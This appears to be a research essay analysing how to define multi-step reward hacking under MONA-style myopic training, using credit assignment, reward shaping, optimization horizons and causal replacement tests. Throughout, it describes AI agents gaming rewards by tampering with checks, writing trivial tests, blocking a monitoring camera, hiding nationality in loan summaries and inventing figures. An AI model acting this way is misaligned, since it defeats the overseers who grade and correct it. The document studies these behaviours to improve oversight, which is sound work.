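Suppose an agent attempts the task in case 3 four times. In one attempt, it changes the setting in its first turn and passes the final check. The other three attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Every token of the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token of the failed ones gets about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the change of setting exactly as strongly as the nine turns of honest work after it.

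Whether this hack is multi-step depends on what ends a step. If only rewards do, the whole episode is one step and every hack in it is single-step, even one that takes a hundred turns to prepare. Myopic training would then be the same as ordinary RL. If responses from the environment also end steps, as in the paper's footnote, the episode has ten steps. The hack is then multi-step, because the change of setting gets no reward in its own step and the credit has to travel back across nine boundaries to reach it.

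MONA can have an effect here only under the second reading, but that reading requires a lot of work from the overseer. The first nine turns have no reward of their own, so without approval they would provide no training signal. The overseer would have to judge each of them, and a 64-turn software task would require 63 judgements per attempt.

Changing how credit is divided within an attempt doesn't necessarily stop the credit at a boundary. He et al. found that only 2.6% to 15.3% of what their models wrote was text the environment acts on, and the rest was reasoning. In training, they gave less weight to reasoning tokens and more to uncertain action tokens. With their smallest model and PPO, success on Sudoku rose from 16.2% to 81.4%. For an agent like the one in case 3, the final reward would still reach the action that changed the setting, so the hack would remain multi-step in the same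 sense.

Adding intermediate rewards isn't enough to make training myopic either. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so early tokens still get credit for what comes much later. A myopic version would keep only the score for the token's own step. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about step-by-step rewards in general. For example, their ordinary-RL agents received a reward after every turn and still hacked.

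Scores of this kind can fall in the middle of a response, because the reward model reads the text after the model has finished writing. In case 2, a designer could score the tests and the code separately without interrupting the model. If training stopped credit from passing between them, the model would lose its incentive to use the exploit, as in case 1. The model would have written the same text in the same way, but case 2 would now contain a reward boundary and count as multi-step.

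### Moving the reward without changing the total

A designer can also move reward between existing steps without changing any episode's return. Suppose that in case 3 an honest agent passes the final check 30% of the time, and an agent that changes the setting always passes. The designer could replace the final reward with an immediate reward of 1 for changing the setting and nothing afterwards. An honest first turn would earn 0.3, and later turns would add 0.7 in total if the attempt passed or subtract 0.3 if it failed.

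Ordinary RL would have the same best policy under either scheme, but myopic training would behave very differently. Under the original scheme, the first turn earned nothing whatever the agent did. Changing the setting on that turn now earns 1 and honest work earns 0.3, so myopic training reinforces the exploit. The exploit has changed from multi-step to single-step, even though the agent's actions and the final check are the same.

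This is a simple case of a general result. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that redistributing the return within each episode leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also described an ideal redistribution, in which the reward for each action is the change it causes in expected return. Expected future reward is then always zero, so an agent can compare its actions by immediate reward alone. With such rewards, myopic optimization uses the same information as ordinary RL.

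RUDDER was designed to speed up learning, which can be extremely slow when rewards are delayed. It trains a network on completed episodes to predict the return, then rewards each action by how much the prediction changes. If changing the setting reliably leads to a pass, the prediction jumps when the setting is changed, and that action is rewarded. A more accurate predictor would reward that change more precisely. Developers have ordinary engineering reasons to move credit closer to the actions responsible. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for assigning credit in language models. Not all of them move rewards, but with so many methods, developers may often change where credit falls without thinking about reward hacking.

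An older technique, potential-based shaping, has a similar effect. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bonuses along an episode cancel except for the first and last potentials, so an agent that loops back to an earlier state gains nothing from the loop's bonuses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that such bonuses never change which policies are optimal, and that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in general. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the second result to cases where the designer already knows something about how the environment works.

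The guarantee applies to agents that maximize the whole return. A myopic agent sees only the current reward and the current bonus, so its behaviour can depend entirely on Φ. It has no reason to change the setting in case 3 if Φ is zero everywhere, but if Φ is the expected final reward, changing the setting earns a large bonus immediately. The second choice of Φ is close to standard advice. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, Ng and his co-authors recommended an approximate value function (an estimate of the expected future reward from each state) as the potential.

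Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of each action's value. With those algorithms, experience can correct a bad potential just as it can correct a bad initial estimate, but a fully myopic agent never sees the later rewards needed to do so.

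### Approval that predicts too well

MONA's approval is a form of reward shaping, so the same problem applies to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem C.3 that with ideal approval, one-step optimization finds a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. Ideal approval here means the expected value of the next state, assuming the best possible play from then on. The agent chooses the action that maximizes:

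immediate reward + expected optimal value of the next state

This is the Bellman optimality condition, the standard condition for an optimal policy. Potential-based shaping gives a myopic agent the same condition when the potential is the optimal value function. The only difference is that shaping subtracts the value of the current state, which can't affect the choice because it is the same for every available action.

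The theorem is meant to reassure readers that MONA doesn't have to sacrifice performance, but "optimal" here means optimal under the training reward, including its flaws. If an exploit earns the highest return, ideal approval will train the agent to carry it out one step at a time, even if no reward is carried back from later steps to earlier ones.

In Camera Dropbox, the training reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. An agent about to push in its first box in view of the camera would get 0.99 and the episode would end. If it first blocked the camera and then pushed in both boxes, it would get at least 1.5, provided it had enough moves left. Approval based on the optimal value of this reward would therefore favour blocking the camera. The experiments avoided this because approval was computed from a different reward, which gave 1 for the first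 box and −1 for any further box. MONA's 0.0% hacking rate therefore depended on both myopic optimization and approval that already reflected the intended behaviour.

In practice, an overseer's approval will fall between a person's judgement and a perfect forecast. Farquhar and colleagues rank several options by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. A prediction market depends on outcomes more. Its traders might notice nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. At the far end, the overseer waits for the final reward, which makes MONA identical to ordinary RL. The paper reports that hacking returned when approval was based on the outcomes of rollouts.

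Heath tried a learned form of approval in Camera Dropbox. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best version produced no observed hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so an agent that had barely learned the task may not have had time to learn the exploit. The second classifier also needs labelled examples of hacks, but MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise them.

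One could repair the credit criterion by treating any reward computed from later outcomes as credit that has already crossed a boundary. The redistributed version of case 3 would then still be multi-step, because the reward for changing the setting comes from knowledge of the final check. Applying this rule would require knowing how each reward was produced, which a log of the episode doesn't record. It would also be unclear how to classify rewards from an experienced human overseer, who has learned what to approve partly by watching how earlier attempts turned out.

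### The four cases

With the rewards as originally described, and without the repair, the criterion gives these answers:

| Case | If only rewards end a step | If rewards and responses end a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial tests, then trivial code, in two turns | Multi-step | Multi-step |
| 2. The same text in one response | Single-step | Single-step |
| 3. A changed setting, then nine honest turns | Single-step | Multi-step |
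| 4. Two unrelated cheats, each with its own reward | Two single-step hacks | Two single-step hacks |

The criterion improves most on the paper's wording in case 4. Under a literal reading of that wording, the two cheats are one multi-step hack. In a single episode, ordinary RL credits the first cheat with the full return of 1.0. But the second reward of 0.5 is available whether or not the agent cheated earlier, so that part of the credit averages out to zero over many episodes. It would not average out if cheating once made the model more likely to cheat again. Even then, each cheat earns its own 0.5, so myopic training would reinforce both.

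The answer for case 4 changes if the same 1.0 is given all at once at the end of the episode and each response still ends a step. Credit for the first cheat must then cross at least one step boundary, so the criterion classifies it as multi-step, even though the two cheats are still unrelated. The same happens to any self-contained cheat early in a task with an outcome-only reward. If an agent invents a figure in turn 3 and a grader accepts it after turn 10, there is only one undesired action, but credit for it must cross seven boundaries.

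## How long the payoff is delayed

Credit for the invented figure has to cross seven boundaries, but under the credit criterion it matters only that it crosses at least one. A second criterion could instead use the number of boundaries, so that a hack is more multi-step the further its action is from its payoff. This makes the distinction a matter of degree. It fits the intuition that changing a setting nine turns before a check is a longer scheme than writing trivial tests one turn before using them. It also suits developers, who can often choose how many steps of later reward an action gets credit for.

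### Units of delay

The length of the delay depends on whether one counts tokens or turns. Suppose a model in case 2 produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning between the tests and the code, and the nine honest turns in case 3 average 300 tokens each. Case 2 then has the longer delay in tokens (20,000 against 2,700), but case 3 has the longer delay in turns (nine against zero).

Case 3 has a longer delay than case 1 if we count turns, but a shorter one if we count rewards. In case 1, the agent collects one reward, for its tests, before the payoff arrives a turn later. In case 3, it waits nine turns and collects no rewards before the payoff. The delay in clock time depends mostly on how long the tools take to run. At 100 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 seconds, while any one of the nine turns in case 3 might start a build that runs overnight.

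Some researchers let the unit vary. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, study options, which are actions made up of many smaller ones, and let the agent's horizon grow as its options get longer. A horizon of five decisions could cover five clicks or five hours of work. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) groups a language-model agent's turns into spans of varying length, assigns credit to each span and divides that credit among the span's turns. The boundaries depend on a threshold that adapts to each training batch, so the same attempt might contain three spans in one batch and five in another.

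The delays below are measured in steps, using the rule in the footnote. A step is one turn in the four cases and one move in a grid.

### Counting the next M rewards

MONA and ordinary RL are the two ends of a range. Between them, Farquhar and colleagues define M-step myopia, which credits an action with the rewards of a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later. That number, M, is the optimization horizon. For the action at step i, training maximizes the expected value of:

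r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + … + γ^{M−1}·r_{i+M−1} + approval

The approval stands in for whatever comes after the window. In this version, M counts the action's own reward, so M = 1 is MONA and M equal to the episode length is ordinary RL. A payoff that arrives d steps after an action falls inside the window if M is at least d + 1.

The paper uses two conventions for M. Its main formula sums the rewards from step i to step i + M, which makes M + 1 rewards, but its appendix says M = 1 is MONA. The version above follows the appendix, as does Heath. The two passages also seem to treat approval differently. The main formula adds it once, at the end of the window, while the appendix adds it to the reward before planning M steps ahead, which would count it at every step.

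Unlike discounting, a hard horizon can rule out an exploit by its delay alone. With γ = 0.5, a reward nine steps away keeps about 0.2% of its weight, so a payoff of 1,000 would still be worth almost 2 to the agent, enough to outweigh an honest reward of 1 now. With a hard horizon of M = 5 and no discounting, a payoff nine steps away counts for nothing, however large it is. With M = 10, it counts in full.

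Even so, the hard horizon completely excludes later rewards only at M = 1. At M = 2, training scores the first action on the rewards at steps 1 and 2, and the second action on the rewards at steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 therefore affects the second action, which affects the reward at step 2, which counts towards the first action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this coupling and say its effects are hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing for the later rewards directly.

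With a learned critic, training can reinforce an action for rewards that come after a hard horizon. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares its own method with an actor-critic algorithm that uses N-step advantages. These give an action full credit for rewards within N steps and none directly for later rewards, but they also include the critic's estimate of those later rewards. If the critic has learned that the changed setting in case 3 leads to a pass, its estimate rises as soon as the agent changes the setting, and even N = 1 reinforces the exploit. M-step myopia avoids this by using the overseer's approval in place of the critic's estimate.

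### Camera Dropbox at different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues tested a range of horizons in Camera Dropbox, the environment in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. The standard version is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole in the bottom-left corner, and a camera that looks along the bottom row from the right. As in the earlier calculation, putting a box in the hole earns 1 and each move subtracts 0.01. The starting position is random, but the agent can always get both boxes into the hole.

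The main experiment used value iteration, which plans exactly instead of learning by trial and error. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, then repeatedly updates each state's value to the best available sum of the next reward and the next state's value. After M updates, the agent picks its action based on the rewards of M steps. Because the method doesn't rely on exploration, the results show which behaviour a given horizon favours, whether or not a learner would find it.

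In a made-up example without approval, an honest agent can push a box in on move 6 from its starting position, while a hacking agent blocks the camera and scores its first box on move 9 and its second on move 14. If M is 5 or less, the agent can't score a box in time, so it has no reason to approach one. From M = 6 to M = 13, it can count at most one box. The honest route earns 0.94 and the blocked-camera route at most 0.91, so the agent behaves as intended. At M = 14, the second box also counts, so the hack earns 1.86 and the agent switches to it.

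The experiment produced the same three behaviours: failure, the intended solution and hacking. Hacking became more common as M grew. Because the distances vary with the starting position, the agents did not all switch at the same horizon.

Approval mainly affected the short horizons. With perfect approval, the agent did the intended task even at M = 1, because the approval guided it towards the box. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance and no hacking. Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

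In a modified version with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the larger M could be before hacking appeared. If each extra box added five moves in the example above, the switch would come at 14, 19 and 24. Larger grids were less useful because they lengthened the honest route as well as the hack. A safe and useful horizon has to be long enough for the honest route but too short for the hack, so it depends on the gap between the two delays. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a designer won't know in practice how complex the hack is and must estimate conservatively.

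For neural networks trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, the released figures that Heath re-checked cover only the two ends of the range, with 91.5% hacking under ordinary RL and 0.0% under MONA. Strong hacking did not appear in Heath's own short experiments, which also included M = 4, but most of those agents had barely learned the task. The PPO results therefore don't show where between the two ends hacking begins.

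### The smallest horizon that finds the exploit

Camera Dropbox suggests measuring delay by the smallest M at which the agent learns the exploit, which is 14 in the made-up example. Unlike a count of steps, this measure takes the size of the rewards into account. Suppose a setup action lowers the reward by 0.3 on the turn it is taken, then raises it by 0.1 on each of the next nine turns. The first payoff comes after one turn and the last after nine, but the agent only breaks even after three. Training first favours the setup at M = 5, which covers the setup's own turn and four payoffs.

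A close precursor is the credit assignment length that Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define. Let G_n(a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Let a* be an action that is best over the whole rest of the episode. The length for that situation is the smallest n at which:

G_n(a*) > G_n(a′) for every action a′ that is not among the best

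The length for a policy is the largest value in any situation it reaches, and the length for a task is the smallest value among its optimal policies. A small change to a task can change its length a lot. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent starts on a cell that shows which of two goals is correct, walks down a corridor and picks a goal. Every wrong move along the corridor is penalized immediately, so the length is 1. In another version, the cell that shows the correct goal is one step behind the start. Stepping back to look is rewarded only at the end, so the length is T, the whole episode.

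Ni and colleagues found that agents built on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, could solve the first maze when it required remembering something for 1,500 steps, but failed the second when the credit assignment length was only 250. These were small models trained from scratch. The results suggest that training may not find an exploit even when the horizon is long enough to favour it. The smallest horizon at which the exploit appears is well defined under exact planning, but with PPO it also depends on the network, the amount of training and luck.

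Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure the difficulty of the search itself. They analyse a simple algorithm, GORP, that tries every sequence of k actions, continues from each one at random m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. It then repeats this for the next step. With A available actions, the effective horizon is:

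H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. When episodes last T steps, GORP needs about T² · A^H steps of experience.

H is surprisingly small in case 3. Suppose the agent has ten options per turn, and random behaviour never passes the final check unless the agent first changes the setting. GORP can then find the hack by trying each opening option once, continuing at random and checking which attempt passes. So k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1, and GORP needs about 1,000 steps of experience. If a different hack works only when the agent picks one particular option in each of the ten turns, H is about 10 and GORP needs roughly a trillion steps. Under exact planning, both hacks have the same smallest horizon, M = 10, because both pay off on the tenth turn.

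Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar comparison using the effective planning window, a quantity from earlier work. It is the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider. In a task that rewards every good action immediately, the window is 1. If all the rewards are moved to the end, the window grows to T, but H barely changes. The smallest horizon under exact planning grows as the window does.

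The effective horizon, H, predicts whether ordinary RL will succeed better than the planning window does. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of 155 deterministic benchmark environments. Across those 95, estimates based on H had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, against 0.69 for the planning window. A long delay is thus only weak protection against a hack under ordinary RL, especially when one easy action is enough. The length of the delay does matter for MONA, because MONA removes later rewards from the objective rather than making the search harder. H would also be hard to apply to language-model agents, because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment's states and transitions.

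### When a longer horizon removes the exploit

The smallest horizon at which an exploit appears would be most useful if the exploit also appeared at every longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen. In their counterexample, an agent makes one choice, up or down, at the start of a three-step episode. With a horizon of one step it goes up and earns 91 in total, but with a horizon of two steps it goes down and earns −91.

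The following rewards would give those totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Down | 0 | 9 | −100 | −91 |

At M = 1 the agent compares 1 with 0 and goes up. At M = 2 it compares −9 with 9 and goes down. At M = 3 it sees all the rewards and goes up again.

Suppose the 100 comes from a check that the agent has tampered with, so that going up is the exploit. The smallest horizon at which the agent goes up is 1, although the large payoff comes two steps after the choice. Raising M from 1 to 2 would remove the hack, and raising it to 3 would bring it back. The credit assignment length is also 1, because it measures when the best action first pulls ahead, even if that action then falls behind.

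One fix is to use the smallest horizon such that the exploit appears there and at every longer horizon. In this example, that horizon is 3. Such a horizon exists for any exploit that earns the highest return over the whole episode, because exact planning over the full episode always finds that exploit.

The repair doesn't help with setups that training finds by accident. Suppose that changing the setting in case 3 also turns off a warning that reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 per turn. Training then favours the change at M = 1 and at every longer horizon, so both versions of the measure give 1, even though the agent still collects its main payoff nine turns later. In such cases the measure gives the horizon that training needs, which can be much shorter than the delay. Farquhar and colleagues argue that short-sighted agents are very unlikely to find long hacks by accident in this way, because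 actions that both look good and lead to bad outcomes much later are hard to find in the real world. That is plausible for elaborate schemes, but less so for case 3, where one change is enough.

### One early action and a long wait

A long delay doesn't imply that the agent is doing anything complicated. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes an "umbrella" task of up to 100 steps in which only the first decision matters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a variant called the Delayed Chain. The agent makes a binary choice at every step, but the first choice alone determines whether it gets 1 or −1 at the end. Optional random rewards along the way make the connection harder to learn. In the Chain-and-Split task from *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent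 has only one available action in every state after the first step, and one of the opening choices leads to a small fixed reward 20 steps later.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses a task with a similar delay but a very different structure. At every step, the agent can take a small immediate reward or choose a second action that gives almost no reward. If it chooses the second action N times in a row, it gets a very large reward. Taking the small reward sends it back to the start.

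With N = 20, the agent needs a horizon of 20 to prefer the large reward, just as it does to make the right first choice in a Delayed Chain of 20 steps. Neither the delay nor the smallest horizon distinguishes these tasks, although the agent has to make the same choice twenty times in the first and choose correctly only once in the Delayed Chain.

The invented figure has the same structure as the Delayed Chain, with one action in turn 3 and a payoff after turn 10. M-step training removes the incentive for it at any M up to 7, provided the overseer doesn't approve of the figure when it appears. MONA can therefore prevent some single-action hacks, although its stated aim is only to prevent multi-step ones. A short horizon also removes the delayed incentive for honest work. An agent that checks a source in turn 3 isn't rewarded until turn 10 either, so only the overseer's approval would encourage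 it to check.

With an outcome-only reward, every action in a turn has the same delay, whether it was dishonest, honestly useful or a waste of time. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the final outcome of a long agent task as a coarse, delayed signal to which the intermediate actions contribute very unequally. It adds evidence from each step, including the environment's immediate response to an action. If an environment responded favourably to the invented figure, this added evidence would also reward the cheat sooner.

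### Ranking the four cases

Counted in turns, and with no rewards beyond those in the original descriptions, the cases come out as follows.

| Case | Delay | Smallest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial tests, then trivial code, in two turns | 1 | 2 |
| 2. The same text in one response | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A changed setting, then nine honest turns | 9 | 10 |
| 4. Two unrelated cheats, each with its own reward | 0 for each | 1 for each |

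Sorting hacks into two kinds by their smallest horizon requires a cut-off. If every hack with a smallest horizon above 1 counts as multi-step, the classification matches that of the credit criterion when each response ends a step. Any higher cut-off needs its own justification. A cut-off of 5, for example, would make case 1 single-step, although it is the MONA paper's clearest example of a multi-step hack. If the horizon were counted in tokens, no cut-off could separate case 1 from case 2, because the agent writes the same text in both.

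The ranking also poorly reflects how much an agent did to bring about its payoff. Case 3 ranks as by far the most multi-step of the four, but its only undesired action is changing the setting in the first turn. If the task ran for twenty turns instead of ten, the delay would grow from nine turns to nineteen, but the agent's cheating would be the same.

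## Whether an earlier action sets up a later one

In case 1 the agent cheats twice, and the second cheat depends on the first. In case 3 it cheats once and then waits. The MONA paper's written definition captures this difference by requiring at least two steps that were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the return, regardless of the delay between them or which steps are rewarded.

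### The replacement test

We can turn this wording into a test for any episode with two suspect steps. We replace the first with an honest step, keep the second as it was, and see whether the return falls. Then we restore the first step and replace the second with an honest one. If the return falls both times, the hack is multi-step. With two steps, this test covers both halves of the wording, because if the return falls when the first step is honest, the first step was necessary and the second wasn't sufficient without it.

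The replacement test is similar to the but-for test in law, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that the but-for test doesn't always identify the cause. The replacement test has the same weaknesses.

With two possible cheats, an episode can have four returns. Combining them gives the interaction term:

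I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

This is how much more the two cheats add to the return together than the sum of what each adds alone. Game theorists use the same quantity for players in a team, and *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) describes it as the effect of adding both players minus their individual contributions. It also equals the extra value the second cheat has when it follows the first cheat instead of an honest step, so it is a natural measure of whether the first sets up the second.

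| | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated cheats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant setups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first row could describe an agent that plants a false record in one turn and cites it in another. Either action alone earns nothing, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and replacing either action loses the whole return.

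The second row is case 4. The interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, as expected for unrelated cheats. But replacing either cheat lowers the return from 1 to 0.5, so the pair counts as a multi-step hack under the literal wording.

In the third row, an agent might disable a check in one turn and delete a file that the check needs in another. Either action alone is enough to let bad work through, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Replacing only one setup changes nothing because the other still works, so neither is necessary.

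Dividing the blame between the steps would hide these differences. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) divides blame for failed agent runs using the Shapley value, which averages what a step adds with and without the other. In a simulated failure that needed two steps, the method correctly gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. But it would give each step 0.5 in all three rows of the table.

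### Sorting a list

Real returns are less tidy. In the sorting example from Test-driven Development, the agent paired ten copies of one already sorted test with the program `return A`. Suppose `return A` would pass 10% of an honest set of tests, because one list in ten happens to be in order. The honest program, `return sorted(A)`, passes every test but loses 0.016 to the length penalty on its eight extra characters. Leaving out the test-writing reward and the penalty for the text that both programs share, the code scores are:

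| Tests | Program | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | `return A` | 1 |
| Trivial | `return sorted(A)` | 0.984 |
| Honest | `return A` | 0.1 |
| Honest | `return sorted(A)` | 0.984 |

The interaction is 1 − 0.984 − 0.1 + 0.984 = 0.9, yet the whole exploit scores only 0.016 more than honest work. The interaction is large because `return A` scores 0.884 less than the honest program on honest tests. On trivial tests it scores 0.016 more, so nearly all of the 0.9 is a loss that the trivial tests prevent.

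The replacement test also gives a lopsided result. Restoring honest tests while keeping the trivial program `return A` lowers the reward by 0.9, but restoring honest code while keeping the trivial tests lowers it by only 0.016. If any loss counts, both steps were necessary and the hack is multi-step, but if losses below, say, 0.05 don't count, the trivial program wasn't necessary and the hack isn't multi-step. Without the length penalty, restoring honest code wouldn't lower the reward, although the interaction would still be 0.9.

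Small thresholds are also hard to apply when returns vary from one attempt to the next. If rewards are pass or fail and about half of attempts pass, distinguishing a difference of 0.016 from chance takes roughly 8,000 attempts with each version.

The interaction term measures how much the cheats depend on each other, not how much reward they earn, so on a harder problem the exploit could have a far larger advantage over honest work and yet a smaller interaction. Suppose the agent's honest program passes 90% of trivial tests but only 40% of honest ones, while its trivial program passes 100% of trivial tests and 10% of honest ones. Ignoring length, the exploit now earns 0.6 more than honest work, but the interaction is 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.4.

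Loan Application is a clearer case. An agent that hints at nationality perfectly in its summary and reads the hint perfectly when it decides would average a reward of 1. If it hinted but decided on cash flow, it would average 0.4, the same as an honest agent. If it wrote a neutral summary and still decided by tone, it would be right half the time and average 0. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0.4 − 0 + 0.4 = 1. The gain over honest work is 0.6, and replacing either step with its honest version lowers the reward by at least 0.6, so any reasonable threshold gives the same classification.

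### Which honest action to use

The result also depends on what the tester puts in place of a cheat. In the sorting example, the interaction equals 1 minus the share of honest tests that `return A` passes. If half the honest tests used sorted lists, the interaction would be 0.5 instead of 0.9.

The agent's own honest work may be poor. Early in training, the agent that Farquhar and colleagues trained wrote a program that returned the larger of two numbers when the task was to return the smaller. Replacing a cheat with work of that quality could reduce the code score to almost nothing, while replacing it with a correct program might barely lower the score. The same cheat could therefore be necessary early in training and unnecessary later, because the agent's honest work has improved.

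Researchers who build tools to find the step where an agent failed face the same choice. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step and would have turned failure into success. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several corrections for each step and attributes the failure to the step if at least one of them reverses it. For reward hacking, that rule would pick out too many steps, since almost any step has some replacement that would lower the return.

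Jaineet Shah instead draws a new action from the same model. This avoids having to define an honest action, but a model that has learned to cheat will usually cheat again. If the model cheats at a given step 90% of the time, and the whole return of 1 depends on that cheat, the cheat will appear to be worth only about 0.1.

Some philosophical definitions of causation make the comparison explicit. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) defines causes contrastively, so that one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In case 3, changing the setting rather than leaving it alone caused the check to pass rather than fail. The claim would be false if the alternative were a different change that also made the check pass.

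*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are, because people's judgements about causes depend on what they regard as normal. The natural replacement for the earlier action would then be whatever a normal agent does at that point. For an agent in training, "normal" has to mean what the designer wants, since the most common behaviour may be the cheat itself.

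### Whether the later steps change too

Suppose a tester replaces the trivial tests with honest ones. If `return A` stays unchanged, the loss is 0.9. But an agent that saw honest tests would probably write `return sorted(A)`, and then the loss is only 0.016. *CausalFlow* and Jaineet Shah both let the later steps change. This is a sensible way to measure the overall effect of an early mistake, but it is less suitable for testing whether two steps work together, because the replacement can alter both. A tester could also use a frozen model for the later step, which can help show whether the agent has learned to make that step work with the earlier one.

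The tester can't always keep the later step. In Camera Dropbox, if the tester removes the move that blocks the camera, the episode ends with the first box, before the later push. The tester can still compare returns, but only by counting the missing push as zero reward.

The tester must also undo what the replaced action did to the environment. If the tester only deletes the change of setting in case 3 from the history that the agent sees, the setting itself will still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that measuring an event's total effect requires restarting from before the event, or changing the history and the environment together. They also argue that researchers can't tell from a finished transcript whether a step caused an outcome or merely accompanied it, so researchers should run the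 alternative.

Restarting an episode faithfully can be difficult because a snapshot may omit part of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored them in new processes with the same random seed. The restored runs diverged from the originals in 9 of the 24 states at a tool-failure rate of 5%, and in 20 at a rate of 20%, because the snapshots omitted the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed the differences. The final grades matched even when the runs diverged, but in an environment where such differences affected the return, they could easily obscure a loss of 0.016.

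### Ordinary steps

An agent that tampers with a test file usually has to open the file first and submit its work afterwards. If a tester checks which steps the hack needs by replacing each one with no action, opening and submitting both count as necessary, and nearly every single-step hack is classified as multi-step. Neither step counts as necessary if the tester instead substitutes what an honest agent would have done, because an honest agent would also have opened the file and submitted its work.

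The philosopher J. L. Mackie dealt with a similar problem in defining causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) illustrates it with a house fire. A short circuit, oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler system are together enough to burn the house down, but they aren't necessary, because an arsonist with petrol could also have done it. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Oxygen is one too. To exclude it, Mackie evaluated causes against a "causal field", a fixed background whose contents don't count as causes.

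A tester could likewise treat opening files and submitting work as background, but there is no neutral way to decide what else belongs there. Halpern and Pearl (2005) accept this for causes in general. Under their definition in *Causes and Explanations*, whether one event caused another depends on which events the modeller treats as variables and which as background. They see this as an advantage because people can then argue openly about which model is better.

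An ordinary step can also become questionable because of what came before it. Suppose an honest agent took over at turn 2 in case 3, noticed the changed setting and changed it back. The return would fall, so by this standard turn 2 was necessary, and so was every later turn in which the agent could have restored the setting. Case 3 would then be a multi-step hack made up of one cheat and nine failures to correct it. But if the honest agent left the setting alone and only did the task in a different way, none of those nine turns would count as necessary.

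### Backups and groups of steps

Replacing one step at a time can fail to identify a multi-step hack when the agent has a backup. Suppose an agent disables a check in turn 2 and submits invented results in turn 10. Both steps are necessary, so the hack is multi-step. Now suppose that in turn 5 the agent also deletes a file the check needs. Either setup step is now enough to stop the check, so neither is necessary. Only the invented results are, and the hack no longer meets the definition of multi-step even though the agent prepared more carefully.

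This is overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Halpern discusses a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each event passes the but-for test, as in the table's row for dependent steps. If either was enough, neither passes, as with the redundant setups. In that second case, Halpern's definition makes the pair the cause and each event only part of it, because preventing the fire would have required changing both.

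The NESS test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as influential in legal theory, gives a better answer for the agent with a backup. Under this test, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Disabling the check and inventing the results are sufficient together, and neither is enough alone. The same is true of deleting the file and inventing the results. The hack is therefore multi-step with or without the backup.

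This suggests that "jointly sufficient, with no step redundant" would be better wording than "jointly necessary". Even the pair in the sorting example isn't necessary for a high score, since honest work scores 0.984.

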